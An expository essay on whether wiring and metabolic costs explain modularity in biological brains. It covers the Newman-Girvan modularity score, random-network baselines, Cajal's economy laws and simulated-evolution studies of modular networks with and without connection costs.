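# Do metabolic and wiring constraints explain modularity in biological brains?

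## What brain modularity means and what a brain pays for its connections

A brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons. Each neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon, which may end a fraction of a millimetre away or at the far end of the body. Anatomists map the connections either between single neurons or between whole brain areas, which are linked by the bundles of long axons that make up the white matter. Both kinds of map are called connectomes. In the connectomes of worms, flies, mice and people, some groups of neurons or areas have many links among themselves and few to the rest of the network. Biologists call these groups modules and the arrangement modularity.

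Why brains are modular is an open question. One long-standing explanation is that connections take up space and material, delay signals and use energy, so natural selection should favour animals whose brains work with few, short connections. A brain with mostly short connections tends to form clusters. Other explanations involve changing environments, the effects of mutation, or the usefulness of modules themselves. Researchers use "modularity" for at least three different properties, and the dispute is hard to follow unless these are kept separate.

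### Three properties with one name

*Structural modularity* is the degree to which a network's connections fall into modules, regardless of what those modules do. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* (Rubinov, 2016) uses "module" in this sense for maps of the connections between brain areas, and discusses modules alongside hubs, which are areas with unusually strong or widespread connections. Neuroscientists commonly suppose that modules work as specialised systems and that hubs combine their results. This is a hypothesis about function, whereas an anatomist can establish from dead tissue alone that a network has modules.

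*Functional specialisation* is the degree to which a part of a network does one identifiable job and is not needed for others. The evidence comes from injuries that take away one ability and spare the rest, and from areas that become active during only one kind of task. Many psychologists and philosophers define modules by this specialisation. According to *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate. A Network Perspective*, such a module need not be a single anatomical structure, since a circuit spread over many places can do one job, and nobody has settled how many jobs a part may take on before it stops being specialised. Conversely, a densely connected group of areas can take part in many tasks.

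In work on single neurons, researchers sometimes call a code modular when each variable has its own neurons. The firing rate of one such neuron might follow the direction of the animal's head, whatever else changes. Other neurons have mixed selectivity, which means that they respond to a combination of variables, such as one head direction at one running speed. This sense of "modular" does not describe wiring. Neurons that each encode a single variable may be thoroughly interconnected, and a densely connected cluster may consist entirely of mixed neurons. A finding that some pressure separates the variables that neurons encode is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the same pressure divides the wiring diagram.

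The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word another meaning in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). In his sense, a module is above all a mental mechanism, such as the one for understanding speech, that deals with a restricted subject matter and has little access to information stored elsewhere in the mind. Because this definition depends on the flow of information, a dense cluster of links, a part with a single job or a neuron tuned to one variable may not count as a module.

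### How to score a wiring diagram

To compare the structural modularity of two brains, or of a brain and a simulation, researchers need to express it as a number. Newman and Girvan proposed the score that became standard, usually written Q, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*.

The obvious candidate would be the share of all links that run inside modules. It fails at once, because anyone can bring it to 100 percent by putting every node into one big module. Newman and Girvan therefore subtracted the share of links that would fall inside the same modules by chance:

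$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

The sum runs over the modules $s$. $L$ is the number of links in the whole network, $l_s$ is the number with both ends in module $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of links attached to it. The squared term corrects for chance. Every link has two ends, so the network has $2L$ link ends, and module $s$ holds the fraction $d_s/2L$ of them. If the ends paired up at random, both ends of a given link would land in $s$ with probability $(d_s/2L)^2$. Q is 0 when the fraction of links inside modules equals the fraction expected by chance, and it cannot exceed 1.

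Take two triangles joined by a single link, a network of six nodes and seven links, and make each triangle a module. Each triangle has three links inside. Its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, because one of them also holds the bridge, so its summed degree is 7 out of 14 link ends. Then

$$Q = 2 \times \left[ \frac{3}{7} - \left( \frac{7}{14} \right)^2 \right] = \frac{6}{7} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.36$$

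Other divisions of the same network have a lower Q. Putting all six nodes in one module gives 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing them into three pairs, one of which is the two ends of the bridge, gives about 0.08. Making each node its own module gives −0.17. The Q of a network is the highest Q of any of its divisions, here 0.36. A large network has far too many divisions to try them all, so researchers rely on search algorithms that find a good one.

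Newman and Girvan tried the score on a karate club whose friendships Wayne Zachary had recorded in the early 1970s, before a quarrel over fees split the club in two. A division into two groups scored about 0.4 and matched the later factions with at most one member misplaced. In one version of their search, though, a division into four groups scored higher. Modules in a network diagram can therefore correspond to real groups, but the division with the highest Q may not match how the system actually splits.

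### Why random networks score well

A Q of 0.5 does not show that something made a brain modular, because random networks can score about as high. Newman and Girvan reported that networks with clear communities usually have a Q between 0.3 and 0.7. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed that a network can reach this range even when every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link, so that no groups exist by design. With 200 nodes and a probability of 0.02, each node has about four links and the network about 400. Dividing the network at random into seven equal modules puts about 8 links inside each module, or 14 percent of the total. Searching for the best division typically puts about 36 links inside each, or 63 percent of the total, which gives a Q of about 0.49.

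This result comes from the number of possible divisions. Any particular division is very unlikely to enclose many more links than average, but 200 nodes can be divided in so many ways that one division will. The effect is strongest in sparse networks. When a node has only a few links, a search can often find a group that encloses nearly all of them, but when it has a hundred, they are spread across the network and every division cuts most of them. In *When are networks truly modular?*, Reichardt and Bornholdt derived an approximate formula for the best Q of a random network, $0.97\sqrt{(1-p)/k}$, where $p$ is the probability of a link and $k$ is the average number of links per node. For a large network, it gives just under 0.5 at four links per node, 0.24 at sixteen and about 0.1 at a hundred.

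Network size also distorts the score. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) points out that the highest attainable Q usually rises with the number of nodes. Comparing the raw scores of a worm with some 300 neurons and a fly with more than 100,000 therefore tells us little.

The remedy is to measure from the level that chance provides. Researchers shuffle the links of the real network while keeping the degree of every node, compute Q for many shuffled copies, and rescale:

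$$Q_m = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}} - Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average Q of the shuffled copies and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest Q that a comparable network could reach, so Qm is 0 for a typical random network and 1 for the most modular one possible. Suppose a sparse network has a Q of 0.55, its shuffled copies average 0.49 and its maximum is 0.85. Its Qm is 0.06/0.36, or 0.17. A denser network with a Q of 0.40, shuffled copies averaging 0.24 and a maximum of 0.80 has a Qm of 0.16/0.56, or 0.29, so it is more modular even though its Q is lower.

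Shuffling a network's links controls for chance but not for the effect of geometry. Guimerà and colleagues also calculated Q for networks whose nodes have positions and link only to their neighbours. A ring of 200 nodes, each joined to the two nearest nodes on either side, has 400 links, the same number as the random network above, and their formula gives it a Q of about 0.83. Yet every stretch of the ring is the same, so the borders between its modules could lie anywhere, and its high Q comes from short links alone. A brain with a high Qm may therefore have modules with real borders, or it may simply have many short connections.

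### What connections cost and what activity costs

The ring makes the cost explanation plausible because short links require fewer resources. But researchers use "cost" to mean two things, which depend on different features of a brain.

*Wiring cost* is the burden of having connections. *Cajal's Law of Dynamic Polarization* (Barberis, 2018) lists several sources of this cost, including the volume that fibres take up, their metabolic needs, the delay and weakening of signals, and the errors that occur when growing fibres have to find distant targets. Researchers usually measure wiring cost as total connection length, sometimes weighted by the thickness or strength of each connection. Simulations and artificial networks represent it with a connection cost, a penalty on the number or length of links.

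Total fibre length captures only one of two conflicting wiring costs. Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, call these construction cost, which is the amount of fibre, and routing cost, which is the distance a signal has to travel and hence its delay. Suppose a cell must reach eighty points. A tree that winds from point to point uses the least fibre but sends the signal on long detours. A star, with a separate fibre to every point, delivers the signal fastest but uses a great deal of fibre. A compromise works well, because adding a little fibre to the minimum shortens the routes considerably. A brain under pressure to save wire would therefore look different from one under pressure to save time.

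*Metabolic cost* is the energy a nervous system uses to keep its tissue alive and to signal. Two brains with identical wiring have the same wiring cost, but if the neurons of one fire twice as often, its metabolic cost is higher. Signalling uses a substantial amount of energy, and faster processing uses more, so *How axon and dendrite branching are guided by time, energy, and spatial constraints* treats energy, along with material and time, as a constraint on the shape of neurons.

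The wiring and metabolic constraints overlap, because a longer axon has more membrane to maintain and uses more energy per impulse. But they create different selection pressures. A penalty on length favours connections between neighbours, which can produce a high Q, as in the ring. A penalty on activity favours less firing. It does not by itself favour one wiring diagram over another, so any argument that energy limits produce structural modules has to explain why reducing activity would favour modular wiring.

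### Ramón y Cajal's three economies

The idea that the need to save resources shapes the nervous system goes back to Santiago Ramón y Cajal (1852–1934), the Spanish anatomist who did most to establish that nervous tissue consists of separate cells. Cajal saw neurons of many shapes, with cell bodies in odd places and axons that emerged from unexpected points, and asked whether this variety had a purpose. In a treatise that began to appear in 1899, he concluded that these features were "morphologic adaptations ruled by laws of economy of time, space and matter", in the translation that Barberis quotes.

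Delgado-García (2015) explains each law in *Cajal and the Conceptual Weakness of Neural Sciences*. Economy of time keeps nerve pathways as short as possible. Economy of matter explains why an axon may spring from the cell body or from a main dendrite, whichever suits its destination. Economy of space packs cell bodies and fibres together without gaps. *One Rule to Grow Them All* puts the same principles in more modern terms, as the conservation of conduction time, cytoplasm (the material of the cell) and space.

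Cajal's favourite illustration was the ganglion, a knot of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord. In a fish, each neuron's cell body sits in the middle of its fibre, and the fibres have to wind around the cell bodies. In a mammal, the cell bodies are at the edge of the ganglion, and the fibres run through the centre in straight bundles. According to Barberis, Cajal saw this as an adaptation that saves conduction time, and argued that faster signals of touch and pain must have helped higher vertebrates in the struggle for existence.

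Budd and Kisvárday note that Cajal neither quantified the three economies nor explained how they interact. He did recognize that they could conflict, with nature in some cases "sacrificing economy of matter in favor of economy of time".

Cajal's laws are most relevant to modularity where they explain nuclei, the clusters of cell bodies found in many parts of the brain. Delgado-García expects neurons with similar functions to pack together because this saves time, space and matter, and gives as an example the abducens nucleus, which helps turn the eyes sideways. It contains two types of neuron, one that drives a muscle of the eye on the same side and one that sends signals to the opposite side. As vertebrates evolved and their eyes moved to the front of the head and had to work together, the two types drew closer. In primates they are fully intermingled and share many inputs.

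This example illustrates economical placement. Barberis presents the modern principle of wiring optimisation as the continuation of Cajal's programme, and it too concerns where cells should go, given their connections. Modularity, however, depends on which connections exist. If every neuron in a group of a thousand were linked to every other, an ideal layout would save fibre, but the network would still have no modules. Pressure to save resources can explain modules only if it removed long connections or kept them from arising. Many neuroscientists now make this stronger claim. In the theory that Rubinov traces back to Cajal, pressure for economical wiring accounts for the modules, and a competing pressure for efficient communication across the brain accounts for the hubs and the resource-intensive long connections.

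### Four explanations and the evidence they need

The cost explanation is that selection against numerous or long connections leaves a network whose remaining links cluster. An alternative, modularly varying goals, applies when the environment sets a series of tasks that combine the same subtasks in different ways. A network with a module for each subtask can then adapt by changing a few links between modules, so selection will keep such networks. According to explanations based on mutation and specialisation, some kinds of mutation thin out links that serve no purpose, and selection for distinct activities in different parts of a network favours parts that can change without disturbing one another. Modules may also have spread because they are directly beneficial. Guimerà and colleagues cite proposals that modules make biological networks more robust, flexible and stable.

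More than one of these explanations can be true, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. A researcher can show that a pressure is able to produce modules by evolving simulated networks with and without it. If modules appear only in the runs with the pressure, it is sufficient under the conditions of the simulation. This does not show that the pressure produced the modules in living brains, because several pressures may each be sufficient. Random networks also reach a fairly high Q without any such pressure, and Guimerà and colleagues warned against inferring an evolutionary mechanism just because Q looks large.

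Finding that real brains are economical does not settle the matter either. Barberis calls reasoning like Cajal's "design explanation", which accounts for a trait by showing that it serves the animal better than conceivable alternatives would. Some of those alternatives may never have existed for selection to reject, so the explanation is not a claim about evolutionary causes. Modules could reduce wiring and yet have originated for another reason. They could also be a byproduct, or spandrel, a word that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture, where it means the triangular space that inevitably forms when builders set arches in a rectangular frame. The wiring explanation itself treats modules as a byproduct of selection for less wiring.

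To show that a pressure actually caused modularity, one would want evidence that the ancestors of living animals faced it, that it produces the particular modules of real brains when set to a realistic strength, and that rival explanations do less well. The cost explanation has already had trouble with the requirement of realistic strength. Rubinov compared the connectomes of the mouse and the fly with model networks, and found that models with the lowest possible wiring cost had modules fairly similar to the real ones. Real brains have a higher wiring cost than that. When Rubinov raised the models' wiring cost to the level measured in the animals, without adding other assumptions, the resemblance became much weaker.

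## Simulated evolution without a connection cost: changing goals, mutation and specialisation

Since 2005, researchers have evolved modular networks on computers without penalising connections. Some kept changing the task, some altered how mutations act, and some required a single network to produce several patterns of activity. In other models, networks have no task and become modular simply by growing through copying.

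In most of these simulations, a program scores each network in a population on a task, copies the better ones more often, and makes small random changes to the copies. After enough generations, the population usually contains networks that do the task well, but they are rarely modular. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually perform slightly better. Starting from a modular network does not help, because there are so many ways to link two modules that at least one link almost always raises fitness.

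### Logic circuits with a changing goal

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon obtained modules by changing the task. Their networks were logic circuits made of NAND gates, which take two true-or-false signals and output false only when both are true. Enough of these gates wired together can compute any logical function. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and one output. Its genome, a string of digits, specified the wiring, and mutations changed the string. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which its output was correct.

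The goal in the control runs was always (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W). XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the circuit had to output true only when X differed from Y and Z differed from W. An engineer would probably build one unit to compare X with Y, another to compare Z with W, and a third to combine the results. This design rarely evolved. In 36 of 50 runs, evolution produced a circuit that made no mistakes, but a typical solution was a compact tangle of ten gates, and the circuits had a Qm of only about 0.12, not far above the level of random networks.

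In the other runs, the goal alternated every 20 generations between this function and (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W). These are modularly varying goals because they share the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine them. Qm rose to about 0.54, and all 50 runs found a perfect solution. A typical circuit had eleven gates in three modules. Two of the modules each computed an XOR, and the third combined their outputs.

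Each time the goal switched, a circuit that was perfect for the old goal gave the wrong output for 8 of the 16 input combinations. Populations nevertheless recovered within about five generations. The two XOR modules could stay as they were, and a few changes to the links of the third module turned an AND into an OR.

### The retina task

Kashtan and Alon repeated the experiment with small neural networks, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. These networks had to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. A pattern on the left counts as an object if at least three of the four pixels are black, or if one or two are black and the black pixels are all in the left-hand column. The rule for the right side is the mirror image. The network has to answer a yes-or-no question for each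 of the 256 possible pictures.

Networks that evolved under the fixed goal of detecting whether there was an object on the left *and* on the right had a Qm of about 0.15. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", Qm rose to about 0.35. The increase was smaller than in the logic circuits but had the same form, since networks tended to process the two sides separately and combine the answers late. The task became a standard test, and Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) later used it in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* to study a cost on connections.

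Both tasks divide cleanly into separate parts because the experimenters designed them that way. No pixel on the left affects whether there is an object on the right. The experiments therefore show that evolution can find a division that exists in the task, but not how often the tasks of living animals divide so cleanly.

### When the goals are unrelated or stop changing

As a control, Kashtan and Alon switched between goals that had no subtasks in common. These populations did not become modular, so changing goals alone was not enough to produce modularity.

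They then took circuits that had become modular under changing goals and held the goal fixed. When selection favoured small circuits even slightly, the modules disappeared within tens of generations. A circuit with only one goal can use fewer gates by sharing them between both comparisons, and each shared gate connects the modules.

This loss of modules complicates the idea that saving resources makes networks modular. In these circuits, pressure for fewer gates destroyed modules, whereas the cost explanation of brain modularity relies on pressure for fewer or shorter connections. An animal that benefits from having fewer neurons and less fibre could face both pressures, with opposite effects on its modules.

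### Why switching goals favours modules

Logic circuits are too irregular for a mathematical analysis of their evolution, so Kashtan and colleagues replaced them in 2009 with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The network is a matrix $A$, a square table of numbers in which the entry $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from input $j$ to output $i$. A goal consists of an input vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the output vector $\mathbf{u}$ that the network should produce from it. The fitness of a network is

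$$F(A) = F_0 - \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 - \lVert A\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u} \rVert^2$$

$F_0$ is the highest possible benefit, the middle term is a small penalty on link strength, with $\varepsilon$ much less than 1, and the last term is the squared error of the output. A matrix is modular if its non-zero entries form separate blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends on its own group of inputs.

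The model therefore does include a cost on links, but in the examples below this cost works against modules. Because the strengths are squared, two links of strength ½ together have half the cost of one link of strength 1. Spreading the work over many weak links therefore has a lower cost than concentrating it in a few strong ones.

In a network with two inputs and two outputs, the first goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). The first output is correct when the two links that feed it satisfy $a_{11} + a_{12} = 1$. On a graph with one axis for each link, the solutions form a line. The modular solution on this line is (1, 0), in which the first output uses only the first input. The solution with the smallest penalty on its links is (½, ½), which mixes the inputs, so evolution under this goal alone ends there.

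The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires $a_{11} - a_{12} = 1$. This is another line, and the fittest point on it, (½, −½), is also non-modular. The two lines cross only at (1, 0). When the goals alternate, the network moves toward each line in turn until it reaches the crossing point, where it meets both goals. The links to the second output likewise end at (0, 1). The resulting matrix is fully modular, even though a non-modular one would be slightly fitter under either goal alone.

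The zigzag is also fast. Under a fixed goal, the network reaches the line quickly but then moves slowly along it, over a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, because all points on the line give the right output and differ only in their small cost. With alternating goals, any point that lies on one line but not at the crossing gives a large error as soon as the goal changes, so the slope is steep in every direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the slow part of the approach has a time constant of 50 units under the fixed goal, compared with about 0.5 under rapidly alternating ones. Simulations with logic circuits also showed a speedup, which was larger for harder goals. It grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took ten times as long had about five times the speedup.

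The matrix example differs from the circuits because a single matrix can satisfy both of its goals, while no circuit can compute an AND and an OR of the same inputs with the same output. Kashtan and colleagues therefore also studied matrix goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. The population first found the modular form, then moved back and forth between two nearby matrices each time the goal switched. The circuits probably became modular for the same reason. A modular circuit is only a few mutations away from solving any of the goals, whereas a tangled circuit that is perfect for one goal may need extensive rewiring to meet the next.

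For the effect to appear in the model, each goal has to last long enough for the population to adapt, but not so long that the network slowly reaches the non-modular optimum. If the goal stops changing, modules decay over a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If the goals are random and there are more than two inputs, their sets of solutions generally do not intersect, and the population wanders around a point that is poor for all of them. Occasionally, random goals share a non-modular solution, which evolution finds quickly, so a speedup alone does not prove that modules caused it.

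Goals can also vary from place to place. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* simulated populations in neighbouring habitats whose goals differed but shared the same subtasks. While each population stayed in its own habitat, its circuits became well adapted and non-modular. When local populations sometimes died out and immigrants from other habitats replaced them, modular circuits spread because their descendants could adapt quickly to the vacant habitat. Lineages still have to move repeatedly between related tasks, even though no habitat has to change.

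### Mutations that multiply

All of these explanations depend on the task varying. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, kept the task constant and looked at mutation instead. Most simulations mutate a link by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues argued that multiplying by a random number is more realistic, at least for molecules. Mutations in a protein change its binding energy with another molecule, and their effects on this energy roughly add up. Binding strength depends exponentially on energy, so the effects on strength multiply.

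The simplest version of their model has two links whose strengths must add up to 1. Under additive mutation, populations spread out along the whole line of solutions. Under multiplicative mutation, they gather near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one link has almost vanished, because weak links tend to stay weak. A 20 percent mutation changes a link of strength 0.5 by 0.1, but a link of strength 0.001 by only 0.0002. Multiplying by a number drawn evenly around 1 also weakens links more easily than it strengthens them, because undoing a halving takes a doubling. The effect does not depend on this asymmetry, though, since it persisted when strengthening and weakening were equally likely.

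In the full model, a signal passes through two layers of links, represented by matrices $A$ and $B$, and the goal is for their product to equal a given matrix $G$. Infinitely many pairs of matrices achieve this. With additive mutation, populations of 500 networks reached high fitness with almost all links in use. With multiplicative mutation, they reached similar fitness with as many links near zero as possible while still meeting the goal, which is six of the 18 links for a three-by-three goal with no zeros.

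A network with few links is not necessarily modular. Modules appeared only when $G$ consisted of separate blocks, so that each group of inputs affected its own group of outputs. Even then, additive mutation did not produce modules. The explanation does not require changing goals, but it does require a divisible task and fairly tolerant selection. When only the very fittest networks could reproduce, populations became stuck in non-modular solutions. Networks often had to become less modular for a while before they could improve, because a new link grew while the one it was replacing was still fading.

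Making mutations remove links more often does not have the same effect as multiplicative mutation. Clune and colleagues found that even when mutations removed links ten times as often as they added them, the networks became neither sparser nor modular, because selection eliminated mutants that had lost a useful link. Friedlander's networks could instead shift work gradually from one link to another, and weakened links stayed weak. A general tendency for mutations to damage connections is therefore not enough to explain modules.

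### One network with several activity patterns

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, started from a problem for the theory of changing goals. The gene network that divides insect embryos into segments behaves as a module in many species, yet the demands on a fly's segments seem unlikely to still fluctuate in the way the theory requires. But an animal's genes are always under varied demands of another kind, because the same genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different tissues. Some genes must behave the same way in every tissue, while others must not.

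The simulated networks had ten genes, each either on (+1) or off (−1). A gene could activate another, repress it or have no effect on it. At each step, a gene was on next if the states of its regulators, with the sign reversed for repressors, had a positive sum. After a few steps, most networks settle into a stable pattern. To measure a network's fitness, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner started it from 500 scrambled versions of a target pattern, flipping each gene with a 15 percent chance, and recorded how close to the target it settled.

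The simulation evolved 200 populations of 100 gene networks. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that produced one pattern of gene states. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both this pattern and a second one, in which five genes kept the same state and the other five had the opposite state. Modularity rose in most populations. In one example, the best network's modularity score, Q, rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and its modules came to match the two groups of genes. Modularity rose because a link between a gene that must stay the same and one that must change makes it harder for both to reach their required states, so selection removes such links.

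The controls support this account. Modularity did not rise when selection continued to favour only the first pattern, or when there was no selection. It also did not rise when the second pattern reversed all ten genes, although the networks learned both patterns. In that case all the genes change together, so there are no two groups to separate. Adding a third pattern that split the genes into smaller groups increased modularity further. The gain from two patterns also lasted for at least 10,000 generations while the task stayed the same, whereas Kashtan and Alon's circuits lost their modules under a fixed goal.

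The resulting modules made later adaptation easier. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner selected networks for three patterns and then added a fourth. Populations adapted to the fourth pattern much faster when it combined the two modules' existing states in a new way than when it was random. Selection had never favoured this evolvability, which was a by-product of modules that arose because they reduced interference.

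One assumption does part of the work. The mutation rule kept the networks sparse. A mutating gene with $r$ regulators, in a network of $N$ genes, lost a link with probability

$$p = \frac{4r}{4r + N - r}$$

and otherwise gained one. With ten genes, a gene with two regulators is equally likely to lose or gain a link, but a gene with five loses one 80 percent of the time. Networks therefore settled at two or three regulators per gene. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner chose the rule because real gene networks have similar numbers, and the controls show that sparseness alone did not produce the increase. But the model does not reveal whether specialisation would have been enough in a densely connected network. Its rule limits the number of links much as a connection cost would, without making links reduce fitness.

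A more serious weakness was that the effect depended on how networks were selected. In *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) later replicated the model with a standard evolutionary algorithm that always kept the ten best networks and chose parents through small tournaments. Modularity fell after they introduced the second pattern. It rose only when they stopped automatically keeping the best networks and made the chance of reproduction proportional to fitness, as in the original. The effect also depended on recombination, the exchange of parts between two parents. The final Q averaged 0.20 without recombination and 0.34 when parents exchanged parts along the boundary between the modules.

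Even in favourable runs, modular networks remained a minority. The most modular networks that Qin and colleagues found had an average Q of 0.50, but they were slightly less fit than the fittest networks, which had an average Q of 0.17. A harder version with 15 genes and seven patterns gave a similar result. Yet when Qin and colleagues took 40 of the fittest, least modular networks and deleted every link between the two groups of genes, 24 became fitter. In one case, removing a fifth of the links raised fitness from 0.9472 to 0.9502. These fitter modular networks did not evolve in the simulations, even though the mutation rule favoured the deletions that would have produced them.

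Noise may be part of the explanation. The simulation draws new scrambled starting patterns in every generation, so the fitness of the same network fluctuates, which can hide small improvements. But the noise also seems to be necessary for modularity to emerge. When Qin and colleagues used the same starting patterns throughout a run, populations became stuck on plateaus where neighbouring networks were equally fit, and modularity did not emerge. Specialisation can therefore produce modules in this model, but only with certain forms of selection. Since nobody knows which form best represents selection on real gene networks, the result is weaker evidence than one might expect from the 200 original populations.

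Other models also suggest that modularity can evolve without changing goals. Soyer (2007), in *Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways*, began with a simple cell-signalling pathway in which one receptor passed two signals to two effectors, the molecules that carry out the response. Constant selection for a separate response to each signal split it into two pathways, which stayed separate as long as mutations rarely created new interactions between existing proteins. The simulations in *Modularity of biological systems* suggest a more direct benefit, since modular gene networks could have many stable states while remaining robust to disturbance. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* makes a related conjecture about the compartments of plant and animal cells, which may have specialised because separate compartments do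 some jobs better.

### Growth by copying

In *Spontaneous emergence of modularity in cellular networks* (2008), Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde modelled the growth of a protein network by gene duplication, without any selection. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, it has two versions of the same protein, which at first bind to the same partners. Later mutations remove some of these links and add others. The model repeatedly chooses a node at random, copies it with its links, deletes some of the copied links and adds a few new ones.

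The resulting networks are modular even though all the networks are equally fit. A node and its copy have the same neighbours, and when one of these neighbours is copied, the new node links to both. Repeated copying makes the connections within a neighbourhood denser, while deletions keep the network as a whole sparse. The assumptions are that new nodes arise as copies of old ones, that most inherited links survive for a while and that random new links are uncommon. Frequent random links would blur the boundaries between neighbourhoods.

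*In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* applied a similar model to protein networks. These networks were more modular than randomly rewired versions of themselves, but the proteins in a module had little in common biologically. The simulation started with two connected nodes and added 300 more, each a copy of a randomly chosen existing node. After each copy, it removed links until the original and the copy shared 90 percent of their links. Modules formed here too, which suggests that those in the protein networks could be a byproduct of growth.

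Copying a single neuron with all its connections is not a plausible mutation, so a version for brains would have to copy larger units. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* considers neural networks that occasionally replicate part of their structure. Performance drops after each replication. Small networks soon recover, but large ones take longer. Whether the new module survives until the network recovers depends on the strength of selection and on chance. The new modules do much the same job as the old ones. Copying can thus multiply modules, but if evolution copies a whole module, something else has to explain how the first one became separate.

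### Do animals face modularly varying goals?

The theory of changing goals has the clearest mechanism of these explanations, but it depends on natural environments changing in a regular way, and nobody has measured well whether they do. In a doctoral thesis, Kashtan suggested that different conditions require different combinations of the same basic functions, such as eating, moving and mating. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015) goes further, calling systematic environmental change ubiquitous. Its simulations, however, had this regularity built in, because the target's 16 traits were grouped into four blocks, and each block could only flip as a whole.

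Espinosa-Soto and Wagner agreed that environments change often but, like Clune and colleagues, were unsure how far they change modularly. A change of climate may affect food, predators and the timing of reproduction all at once, in ways that do not correspond to separable subtasks. Partly regular change might still be enough to favour modularity. In *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, do O and Whitlock (2023) simulated populations in which the ideal values of several traits shifted over the generations. When the shifts were correlated, the traits could become more strongly correlated too. This supports the idea that organisms come to reflect patterns in environmental change, but it concerns the inheritance of traits, not the wiring of networks. Outside simulations, the best-known support comes from the metabolic networks of bacteria in changing habitats, and bacteria have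 no neurons.

The pace of change matters as well. On the retina task, Clune and colleagues found that changing goals had a weaker effect when the changes were too slow. In the solvable model, goals must switch before the network has had time to drift to its non-modular optimum. Kashtan and Alon switched goals every 20 generations, which would be about 500 years for humans. Goals might be able to switch more slowly for a brain, which is far larger than a circuit of eleven gates and may take much longer to lose its modules. But they would have to keep switching fast enough for as long as the modules exist, and some divisions of the brain are hundreds of millions of years old.

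Brains pose an additional difficulty because most animals eat, move and mate within one lifetime, often within one day. They cannot wait for mutations to rewire them between tasks, so selection favours a brain that can do all of these things. On this view, the goal is constant and has many parts, which resembles Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's requirement that a single network produce several patterns. Interference between tasks could then favour separate circuits even in a stable environment. However, their model describes ten genes that settle into fixed states, while a brain also learns, and learning can reduce interference without changing the inherited wiring.

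Applying any of these models to brains also requires an assumption about how mutations change connections. In the simulations, a mutation typically changes one link or copies one node. The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and the brain has some 86 billion neurons, so genes cannot specify connections one by one. They control how types of neurons grow, where their axons go and which cells they connect to. A mutation in such a gene may alter millions of connections at once, mostly between nearby neurons. Friedlander and colleagues' argument from binding energies is plausible for the proteins involved, but it does not follow that the strengths of connections between brain areas also mutate multiplicatively.

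## Simulated evolution with a cost on connections

Clune and colleagues kept the task constant and penalized connections instead. The idea that modules are a side effect of saving wire was already old in 2013, but nobody had tested it in evolving networks. The nearest precedent was a 1992 study in which Jacobs and Jordan trained networks instead of evolving them. Bullinaria failed to replicate their result with other learning methods.

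### One task and two objectives

The networks had to solve the retina task, and the goal was always to answer yes only when there was an object on the left and another on the right. Each network had eight inputs, one output and three layers in between, with at most eight, four and two units. Units could connect only to the next layer, which limited a network to 106 connections. In every generation, each network had a 20 percent chance of gaining a connection and a 20 percent chance of losing one. Other mutations changed the strengths of connections and the thresholds of units.

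Clune and colleagues ran 50 simulations of evolution that selected for performance alone and 50 that selected for both performance and low connection cost. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

The cost of a network was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections, so one connection of length 4 added as much to the cost as 16 connections of length 1. The inputs and the output had fixed positions. Before calculating the cost, the program moved all the other units to the positions that minimized the sum. Evolution could therefore lower the cost only by changing which units were connected.

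Many simulations would subtract the connection cost from the performance score, which requires deciding how much performance a unit of wiring is worth. Clune and colleagues avoided this decision by using an algorithm that compares networks on performance and cost separately. It favors a network that is at least as good as another on both objectives and better on one. If one network performs better and the other has a lower connection cost, it favors the one with fewer similar competitors. Because performance presumably matters more to an animal than wiring does, the algorithm included cost in the comparison only 25 percent of the time and otherwise selected the better performer.

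At the end of each run, Clune and colleagues examined the network that performed best. The median Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. To see whether the modules matched the task, they divided each network into the two modules that gave the highest Q. In 56 percent of the runs with the cost, all the left inputs fell into one module and all the right inputs into the other. In 39 percent, one unit gave the correct answer for the left half of the retina and another for the right half. Neither occurred in any run without the cost.

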